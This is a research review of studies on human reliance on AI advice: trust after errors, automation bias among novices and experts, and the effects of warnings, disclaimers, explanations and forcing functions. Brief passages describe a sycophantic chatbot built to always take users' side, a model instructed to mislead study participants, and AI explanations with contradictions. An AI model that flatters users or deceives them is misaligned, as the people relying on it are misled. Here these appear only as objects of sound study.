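Users also need to know how accurate their own judgments are. In Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), *Adapting to the algorithm*, 162 students judged whether a field of dots was drifting left or right, and could wait one second to get advice. The researchers told them that the advice was right 70 percent of the time on both easy and hard images. In training, students were right on about 94 percent of easy images but only 53 percent of hard ones, so their best strategy was to ask for advice on every hard image and no easy ones.

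The students were right to ask for help more often on hard images than on easy ones, but they still asked too seldom. They asked on about 8 percent of the easy images and 30 to 40 percent of the hard ones, with the 40 percent coming from students who had practised on hard images with feedback. This practice did not make them better at the task, so its main benefit may have been to show them how often they were wrong.

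### The number, difficulty and timing of errors

The claim that people abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes comes from five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, with about 2,400 participants. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done. Some first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model along with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new cases.

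People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments, so rejecting it cost people money. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the rejection to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But participants had to commit to one forecaster for every case, so the experiments measure delegation and cannot show whether people who see each recommendation would reject the good ones. The students whose model was never right still followed it 61 percent of the time.

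In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used bids to measure reliance on generative AI. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the prompts themselves. A success earned 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best to bid what the chance is worth to them.

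The researchers registered four predictions in advance:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors lower bids | Supported: average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids more than errors on hard ones | Not supported: 23 against 25 cents (p = 0.16) |
| This difference is larger after several errors than after one | Not supported |
| Errors on easy diagrams lower bids at least as much as two extra errors on hard ones, within a margin of 5 cents | Supported for three easy against five hard errors, but not for one against three |

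The partial support for the last prediction means little. Two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents, so the prediction could hold within a five-cent margin even if difficulty had no effect.

Participants responded only weakly to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate just shown, and wanted to maximize average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid less because they disliked risk or doubted their own prompts, but this does not readily explain why their bids varied so little.

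The result on difficulty also does not show whether people learned where the tool failed, because the predictions concerned bids averaged over simple and complex diagrams. A participant who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams could have bid less for those and more for complex ones, and the average would have hidden this, just as an acceptance rate can hide an improvement in telling good advice from bad.

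Earlier studies conflict on whether early or late failures reduce trust more. One found that late failures did, but it measured trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in participants' memory. Another found that early failures did, but it added up trust ratings from the whole session, so a late failure could lower only the few ratings that came after it. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) avoided both problems in *How Can I Trust You?* by comparing ratings from just before and just after each failure.

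Forty people rode in a simulated self-driving car that swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds twice during a 15-minute drive. The swerves came early in the drive for 20 people and late for the other 20. Trust fell by 31 percent after early failures and 35 percent after late ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the true difference could be more than ten points in either direction.

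In the early group, trust dropped at once, began to rise within 10 seconds of the second failure, and recovered fully over several ratings. Eye-tracking showed that drivers also looked at the road more after the failure, but they returned to their videos less gradually than their trust recovered. By the end of the drive they were watching the road no more than at the start. Whether this was complacent depends on how likely another swerve was, and the drivers had no explanation of the first two to help them judge that.

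### When trust ratings and behaviour diverge

The drivers' trust and monitoring changed in the expected directions. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), participants' behaviour changed but their trust ratings did not. Eighty online participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose in steps from 50 to 100 percent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the rest. Participants rated their trust after every ten images.

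Average trust stayed flat in both groups. When people disagreed with the aid, they tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (p < 0.001). Holland and colleagues conclude that people's dependence on a machine can change independently of their trust in it.

People could have produced this pattern without learning anything about the aid. A person's first answer is always wrong when a perfect aid disagrees with it, but often right when the aid that disagrees is correct only half the time. If people are less sure of their wrong answers, they will switch more often with the better aid even if they think both are equally good. The participants also seem to have had no feedback, which would explain why their trust did not change.

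Jones and colleagues found the opposite mismatch, with students' ratings reflecting the models' accuracy better than their choices did. Without feedback, students rated the always-right model as saying incorrect things less often (3.0 out of 7, against 4.0 for the other two), but followed all three equally often. With feedback, students rated the never-right model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61 percent still sided with it on the final question. Similarly, in the bidding study, errors on easy diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI more than errors on hard ones, but did not significantly lower their bids.

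A person can doubt an adviser and still follow it without contradiction when they have no better idea. This may explain some of the switching by students who were unsure of their answers. But it is a weak justification for switching by students who had just seen the model fail four times out of four, because that record is a reason to choose the opposite answer on a two-option question.

These students were also unsure why the model had been wrong. They rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and instructions to mislead them (5.9) as about equally likely explanations. The feedback showed them which answers were wrong, but not why. Someone who blames gaps in a model's knowledge may reasonably keep using it for other subjects, which would be a serious mistake if the model had instructions to mislead.

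## Whether novices rely differently from experts

The students who kept following a model's advice just after it had been wrong knew little about the subject of the questions. Experts might have done better, but "expertise" can mean skill at the task, knowledge of AI or confidence in one's own judgment, and each should affect reliance differently.

A skilled person gets more answers right alone, and so agrees with more of the correct advice and less of the wrong advice. This better discrimination can raise or lower the overall acceptance rate. Suppose a machine is right on 75 percent of two-option questions. Someone who ignores its advice and guesses will agree with it 50 percent of the time. Someone who ignores its advice but is right 90 percent of the time will agree with it 70 percent of the time, if their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's.

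Knowledge of AI should bring a person's overall tendency to accept its advice closer to what the AI's reliability justifies. It should help them tell correct advice from wrong advice only if they know which cases the AI tends to get wrong. Self-confidence should make people less likely to accept advice, whether correct or wrong, and it helps them tell the two apart only if they are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

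### Skill at the task

In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The volunteers judged 40 clips alone and later another 40 with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 75 percent of the time. The researchers sorted the volunteers into three groups by their accuracy without the AI.

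| Accuracy alone | Players | All advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 16 | 74% | 77% | 64% | 67% |
| 68% | 33 | 67% | 77% | 40% | 74% |
| 88% | 9 | 73% | 91% | 20% | 88% |

The weakest and strongest players accepted almost the same share of the advice, but the weakest made nearly three times as many errors.

Most of this difference probably comes from how well the players could judge for themselves. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the strongest players would have agreed with 88 percent of its right advice and 12 percent of its wrong advice without seeing the advice, which is close to what they did. The weakest players would have agreed with about half of each kind. The AI therefore influenced the weakest players much more, and they gained from it, though they would have gained more by accepting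 all of its advice, which would have made them 75 percent accurate.

Sorting people by a test score can make the lowest scorers falsely appear to improve, because some of them were just unlucky on that test. Luck explains little here, since the weakest group had also scored only 53 percent on 20 earlier practice clips. The strongest group had scored 83 percent on those clips, so it may have been slightly lucky to score 88 percent without the AI, which could hide a small benefit from the advice.

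Skill also varies with the kind of case. Players recognised flowing vessels better than stalled ones. They accepted 32 percent of the AI's wrong advice when nearly all its mistakes were calling flowing vessels stalled, but 52 percent when an equally accurate AI's mistakes were mostly missed stalls. People can catch an AI's mistakes more easily if it fails on cases they judge well.

### Screeners who comply more but gain less

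An experiment on airport security seems to contradict the idea that novices accept AI advice more readily than experts. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019) asked 30 certified screeners and 31 students to find guns and knives in X-ray images. Half of each group could use an aid that always gave an alarm when a bag contained a weapon, but sometimes gave a false alarm or marked the wrong item.

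| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Detection without the aid (d′) | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| Detection with the aid (d′) | 2.33 | 1.49 |
| Weapons located without the aid | 74% | 42% |
| Weapons located with the aid | 78% | 57% |
| Agreed with the aid's alerts | 76% | 58% |
| Agreed with the aid's silence | 96% | 88% |

The aid helped the students but made no detectable difference to the screeners. The evidence that students benefited more was borderline for detecting weapons (p = 0.06) and clear for locating them (p = 0.009). Yet the screeners agreed with the aid more often than the students did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted it.

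Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners estimated the aid's reliability better than students did, because screeners followed 76 percent of its alerts and it was 75 percent reliable. But people whose acceptance rate matches an aid's reliability are not necessarily using it well, and the screeners' own skill can explain the difference between the groups. Judging by the scores of people who worked without the aid, screeners flagged about 76 percent of the bags with weapons and 6 percent of the harmless ones, while students flagged 48 and 11 percent.

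If four in five alerts were for bags that contained a weapon, screeners who ignored the aid would have agreed with about 62 percent of its alerts, and students who ignored it with about 41 percent. When the aid gave no alert, screeners would have agreed with it 94 percent of the time and students 89 percent. These gaps between the groups are similar to the observed ones. By this rough calculation, the aid raised agreement with alerts by about 15 points in both groups, and students gained more because they had been missing more weapons.

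### How wrong advice affects doctors

Wrong advice can mislead experienced people too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which mammogram readers assigned each image a category on a standard scale. A computer suggested categories, some of them deliberately wrong.

| Readers | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
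|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Moderately experienced readers were 24.8 percent accurate when the suggestion was wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives the higher figures as accuracy with correct advice, not accuracy without advice. The drop therefore does not show how many errors the wrong suggestions caused, because readers might have misjudged some of those images anyway.

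The figures limit how often readers could have accepted the AI's suggestions, because a reader who accepts a suggestion is right if it is right and wrong if it is wrong. The inexperienced readers accepted about 80 percent of the right suggestions and at most 80 percent of the wrong ones, so they may not have distinguished between them. The very experienced readers clearly did, since they accepted 82 percent of the right suggestions and at most 55 percent of the wrong ones. Both groups could have accepted fewer wrong suggestions than these maximums, because a reader can reject one wrong category and choose another.

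In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, it changed how often readers rated the scan as unremarkable.

| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
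| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without the AI, the groups rated these scans almost identically, so the inexperienced readers were more easily swayed by it, not just worse at reading the scans. But each percentage is based on 30 readings, and it is impossible to tell from the results for false findings alone whether the most experienced readers also gave less weight to correct findings.

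A little experience may not help novices resist wrong advice. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 47 medical students and new doctors to diagnose a lung disease from a scan. They were right 77 percent of the time without advice, 90 percent with correct advice and 55 percent with wrong advice. The scan and a table of measurements on the screen both contradicted the wrong advice. In the wrong-advice case, 36 participants first reached the right diagnosis, but at least 12 of them abandoned it.

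Participants who resisted the wrong advice did not differ detectably from the others in clinical experience or in how expert they considered themselves. However, none of the participants had practised for more than a year, so the study could not have detected a benefit that takes ten years to develop. They also knew the system was supposedly 90 percent accurate, which gave them good reason to doubt themselves.

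Readers in these medical studies had at least some medical training, so even the "inexperienced" ones were not novices as defined earlier. If the pattern extends to people without medical training, they should be even worse at spotting wrong advice, but these studies did not include them.

### Knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) predicted that people who know nothing about AI will distrust it, people who know a little will trust it too much, and people who know a lot will trust it about as much as they should. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents judged whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

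Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI using a short quiz, what the person had heard or read about AI, and experience such as programming. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with middle scores and 16 percent for those with the highest.

The rise and fall fits the prediction, but about half the advice was right, so the 25 percent includes both corrections and mistakes. The rates also include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person from the start.

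The drop in switching among people with the most AI background is weaker than it looks. Based on the published coefficients, switching peaks at a background score of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three-quarters of people scored below about 0.31, so for most people, more background in AI went with more switching. The 16 percent figure matches the model's prediction for a score of 1, which nobody had. At the highest scores anyone reached, the model predicts about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no AI background.

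Another result, from Horowitz and Kahn, bears more directly on whether people can tell good advice from bad. Among people who had done poorly in practice rounds, they counted how many switches corrected a mistake rather than replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Corrections rose from about 50 percent of switches among those with the least background in AI to nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Knowing more about AI may have helped people choose when to switch, but general education or attention to the task may also explain the difference. The calculation also leaves out all the advice that people rejected.

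The survey dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, so it records how people then responded to the word "AI".

### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

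| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the survey | 2025 | 2022 |
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted for wrong-advice trials only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The results cover only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues concluded that the cadets were less likely to over-rely on advice but just as reluctant to take good advice. The conclusion about reluctance depends on how the researchers counted.

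The shares of all trials are calculated from 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public. These totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, even when the advice was right, although the paper describes them as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. Everyone had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, which gives about 524 and 1,560 trials. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates of following it were about twice as high, but the cadets' rate was still less than half the public's.

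The 45 percent figures are more misleading. If half the trials had correct advice, about 90 percent of those trials counted as rejections, probably because the researchers counted everyone who did not switch, including people who already had the right answer.

If people's first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, the cadets were already right in about 200 of their 229 "rejections". That leaves about 30 real rejections, or 12 percent of the trials with correct advice, compared with about 300, or 38 percent, for the public. These estimates are rough, because first answers may have been more or less accurate than practice answers. They still suggest that the cadets rejected correct advice much less often than the public, as well as accepting wrong advice less often.

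Much of that advantage could come from skill at recognising aircraft. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores in their model of wrong-advice trials, and the cadets still did better, but five practice questions measure skill only crudely. Background in AI made no detectable difference in that model. The cadets' average score of 0.41 is close to the peak of the 2022 curve, where people switched most, although the researchers had since changed how they calculated the score.

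The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when they read that testing was still under way (8.5 versus 4.6 percent). The public barely responded to the difference. Relying more on a better-tested adviser is normally sensible, but it could not improve accuracy here because the advice was equally likely to be right under either description.

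The three years between the surveys also make it hard to credit military education for the difference. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task has not changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. But by 2025 many people had seen chatbots make confident mistakes, which may have made civilians more cautious too. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries. A survey of American civilian students in 2025 would have been a much better comparison.

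Training in AI does not reliably protect people from wrong AI advice. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. A doctor who knows that models make mistakes still has to work out whether a particular diagnosis is wrong.

### Confidence in oneself

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested whether people who overrate their own skill reject too much advice. The 249 online participants answered logic questions with four options, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each batch. Afterwards, participants estimated how many they had got right.

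| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it accurately | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched to right advice when first wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |

People who overestimated themselves switched less, as He and colleagues had predicted. They also seem to have judged poorly when to switch, since they did worse with both right and wrong advice. The results for wrong advice are uncertain, because each person saw only two wrong recommendations and may not have started with the right answer on either.

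The comparison is also partly circular. Suppose two people each think they got four questions right. One accepts good advice and gets five, and the other rejects it and gets three. The study would label the second person an overestimator because they rejected the advice, and then find that overestimators reject good advice.

Results from a second batch of questions strengthen this concern. Among participants who completed a tutorial between the batches, accuracy fell from 73 to 55 percent for those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46 to 51 percent for those who had overestimated themselves. He and colleagues attribute such changes to the tutorial, but the two groups would also have moved closer together if luck had partly determined who was in which group. Asking participants to rate their skill before they saw any advice would have been a fairer test.

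Horowitz and Kahn treated practice scores as a measure of self-confidence, since respondents had learned how well they did. People with no right answers in practice changed their answers after AI advice just over 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect scores. But practice scores also measure skill, so the result cannot show whether good performers switched less because they felt sure or because they could see that the advice was wrong.

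Professional experts may also discount advice from machines. Logg and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "algorithm appreciation" for giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. According to He and colleagues, Logg's team also found that experts may discount algorithmic advice more than laypeople do. Inkpen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment by Gaube and colleagues. All the advice on chest X-rays came from human experts, but some of it was labeled as AI advice. Radiologists rated the advice labeled as AI lower in quality, while physicians with less expertise in the task did not.

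Discounting advice can be sensible. Consider a hypothetical machine that answers 75 percent of two-option questions correctly and whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the people it advises. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time will be right in three out of four disagreements with the machine, so they should usually keep their own answer. A novice who is right 55 percent of the time will be wrong in about seven out of ten disagreements, so they should usually switch.

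Experts who make little use of AI advice miss chances to avoid errors when the AI is better than they are. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic problems with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. These scores are dated because GPT-4 is now an old model, but physicians who made equally little use of a stronger model would fall even further short of what it could achieve alone.

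### Accepting more or discriminating worse

Novices are worse than experts at telling right advice from wrong. The blood-vessel players, the mammogram readers and probably the cadets fit this pattern. The simplest explanation is that people who can do the task can check the advice.

The evidence that novices accept more advice overall is much weaker. The weakest and strongest blood-vessel players had almost the same acceptance rate, and students agreed with the baggage aid less than screeners did. But these rates include answers that people would have given anyway. Advice changed the judgments of the weakest blood-vessel players and the inexperienced aneurysm readers more than those of stronger players and more experienced readers, so novices probably do rely more on the machine. Many of them are right to do so because the machine is more accurate than they are, and some still accept too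 little of its good advice.

To test whether novices are more inclined than experts to accept AI advice or are worse at judging whether it is right, researchers would have to make the two groups equally accurate without advice, for example by giving the experts harder images. Both groups would answer first and then see the same mixture of right and wrong advice. Novices would be more inclined to accept advice if they switched their answers more often than experts after both kinds, but worse at judging it if they did so only after wrong advice. The aneurysm study comes closest to this design because its groups rated the false-alarm scans alike without AI, but it would need the same comparison for scans with real aneurysms.

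The same experiment could test the effect of knowledge of AI by teaching a random half of each group which kinds of image the machine gets wrong. Participants could also rate their confidence before seeing the advice, so that a bad decision about the advice could not affect the rating.

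## Warnings, explanations and other ways to improve reliance

Besides the feedback and transparent displays described earlier, designers have tried warnings, explanations, forced delays and machines that sometimes give no advice. Each should be judged by whether it reduces misuse without increasing disuse by as much. A measure that reduces misuse only by making people accept less advice has not made them better at telling good advice from bad.

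As before, the comparison has to use numbers of errors rather than rates. If a machine is right 80 percent of the time, a warning that lowers the rate of misuse by 20 percentage points but raises the rate of disuse by five points leaves the total number of errors unchanged.

Measures that make people accept more advice can also make them accept more wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 adults with some experience of used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with help from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. The second group accepted more of the correct advice (77 against 68 percent) and more of the wrong advice (65 against 56 percent). Their d′, which measures how well they told correct advice from wrong, was about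 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first group.

Their error rate was still lower, at 33 percent rather than 38, because most of the advice they accepted was right. They would have made even fewer errors if they had accepted all the advice. If the AI had been right less than about 47 percent of the time, the same change in behaviour would have added errors.

### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

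Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings with an invented disease. Participants looked at tissue samples of dark and light cells and decided from the majority colour whether a patient was ill. An AI suggested an answer for each of the first 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

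In the first experiment, 175 university students read either that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80 percent were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 online participants, tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows errors on the mix of colours that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
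|---|---|---|
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the two framings did not differ significantly. The only clear difference appeared in the second half of the trials with AI, between students who read "20 percent wrong" and those who read nothing.

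In the first two experiments, the information seems to have improved reliance. Misuse fell, and people made about as many errors as before on samples where the advice was correct. But checking the advice was easy in this task, since anyone who doubted the AI could look at the cells and see which colour was more common. A warning gives people a reason to check the advice, so it can do little for those who have no way to check it.

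In the third experiment, the warning that had worked in the second made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants using the AI made errors on 32 percent of the samples it got wrong, compared with 4 percent for people working without it. Correct advice reduced errors on samples with the opposite mix of colours from 13 percent to between 3 and 5 percent. Over all 60 samples, people made about four errors with the AI, whether or not they were warned, and two without it.

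Many participants kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was turned off. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning reduced this effect, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this benefit is weaker than the first comparison suggests.

Other attempts to make people more sceptical have had worse results. TRR 318, a research group at Paderborn University, reports that when Peters and Scharlau urged people to distrust an AI whose advice deteriorated during an image task, performance did not improve and tended to get worse. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave high-school students a text on how ChatGPT works and where it fails, then maths puzzles with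 suggestions that were wrong half the time. Students adopted 52.1 percent of the wrong suggestions. According to a summary from the University of Warwick, the text did not significantly reduce how often students accepted wrong suggestions, but it did lead them to reject correct ones more often.

Warnings can also lower people's trust in an AI without measurably reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Banners warning that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were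 in the right.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The explicit banners lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, slightly less than the smallest effect on trust, and the margins of error allow for a somewhat larger change. Either way, the effects were small. Personal conflicts also have no correct answer to check against, so the experiment cannot distinguish misuse from sensible agreement.

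### Disclaimers, highlighted doubts and hidden answers

A designer can also change the advice itself. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three ways of doing so with 400 online participants. Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered, read advice that GPT-4o had written in advance, then answered again. Half the advice on the reasoning questions was wrong.

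One group read plain advice with a short explanation. A second read the same advice followed by a one-sentence disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third read advice with red and pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth read advice that gave reasons for an answer without stating it, or left out the last step of the calculation, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

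The table covers cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, a person counts as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards it.

| Advice format | Law test: misuse | Law test: disuse | Jars: misuse | Jars: disuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighting | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
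| Hidden answer | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

On the law test, highlighting and hidden answers significantly reduced misuse. Disuse rose by 14 and 8 points, respectively, but either increase could be due to chance. This highlighting marked doubt, unlike the highlighting in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel experiment, and people became warier of both good and bad advice.

The results look worse for a more reliable machine. If people behaved the same way but the advice was right in four out of five disagreements, they would choose badly in 38 of 100 disagreements with plain advice, 46 with highlighting, 41 with a hidden answer and 32 with the disclaimer.

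The disclaimer was the only format that seemed to reduce both kinds of error, and only on the law test. With the disclaimer, the ratio of acceptance of helpful advice to acceptance of harmful advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This was one of 36 comparisons, and Bo and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so a result this strong could easily occur by chance. Final accuracy on the law test did not differ significantly between plain advice and any other format. Bo and colleagues also counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as misuse, although it adds no error.

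For the jars, hiding the answer raised disuse from 20 to 55 percent, and people then followed good and bad advice equally often. Disuse still rose from 9 to 33 percent (p < 0.001) if any movement towards the advice counts as following it. Some people probably decided that the missing sum was not worth doing.

Reading a disclaimer took almost no extra time, but nobody had to read it more than four times, and users who see it every day may stop noticing it. Highlighting slowed people down, and those who saw it rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In the jar task, people with a hidden answer spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, as people with plain advice.

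### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation helps people catch mistakes only if checking the advice with it takes less effort than redoing the task. Suppose advice is wrong one time in five, an error costs the person 50 cents, and a check always reveals and corrects it. The check is then worth 10 cents on average, so someone who values their time at 12 cents a minute should spend up to 50 seconds on it. If the only way to check is to redo the task, which takes three minutes, this person will accept the advice unchecked. They would check it if an explanation cut the time to 20 seconds, but not if the explanation took two minutes to follow.

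Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) developed this cost-benefit account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. According to the evidence summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking is easy compared with solving the task alone. A line drawn through a maze meets this condition, because following the line is quicker than finding the way out. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) similarly argues that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify an answer. The account also fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people became more selective when they received payment and feedback, since payment makes checking more worthwhile.

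An explanation may impress people who don't check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) shows this effect and a way to avoid it. In August 2024, 308 US adults answered factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain more water. The researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong. Half of the AI's answers were right, and each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

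| The AI's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 58 s |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 64 s |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 79 s |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 82 s |

Explanations made people agree more with the AI's answers, both right and wrong. With sources alone, people agreed with more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, but took about 20 seconds longer per question. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither.

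Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people clicked more often. Most people who clicked still gave the AI's wrong answer, although the sources were generally accurate.

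Some of the AI's explanations contained contradictions. In one, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contained such a contradiction and 83 percent when it did not. The contradictions appeared in explanations for only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

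People check more when the evidence is in front of them. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 online participants judged eight factual claims with an AI that was right on half of them. They could accept its verdict or choose to do more research. Two documents with evidence were one click away on the same screen, and 64 percent of participants opened both for every claim. Participants accepted 73 percent of the correct verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones. This 37-point gap is far larger than the gap in the experiment with links.

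Explaining the verdict or the AI's uncertainty made no detectable difference to either rate, but it did reduce checking. People without an explanation opened all the evidence in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 56 percent for people with one. Every group had evidence available, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence helped. Participants could also reject a verdict without giving their own answer, which probably made rejecting easier.

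People are poor judges of what helps them evaluate AI advice. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), participants most often flagged a model's correct reasoning as wrong when it was laid out in the ways they rated best for finding errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people's trust in step-by-step reasoning depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion, even when the steps were flawed.

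### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people think about the problem, such as answering before the advice appears. Checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose in medicine and aviation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. But people found the most effective versions the most frustrating and complex, as *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recounts.

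Reducing misuse is only half of the test, and forced thinking could do that just by making advice more tiresome to accept, as hiding the answers did in the jar task. *Who Does What?* (2026) also notes research in which forcing functions may have made automation bias worse. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment had a forcing function, because they all answered before seeing any advice. Those who read plain advice still followed more than half of the bad advice on the law test.

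Designers can instead leave out the recommendation and help people weigh the possible answers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people performed equally well with this approach and with ordinary recommendations. Recommendations shifted people's leaning but did not improve their discrimination. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but recommendations shifted their leaning as much as that of people who knew less.

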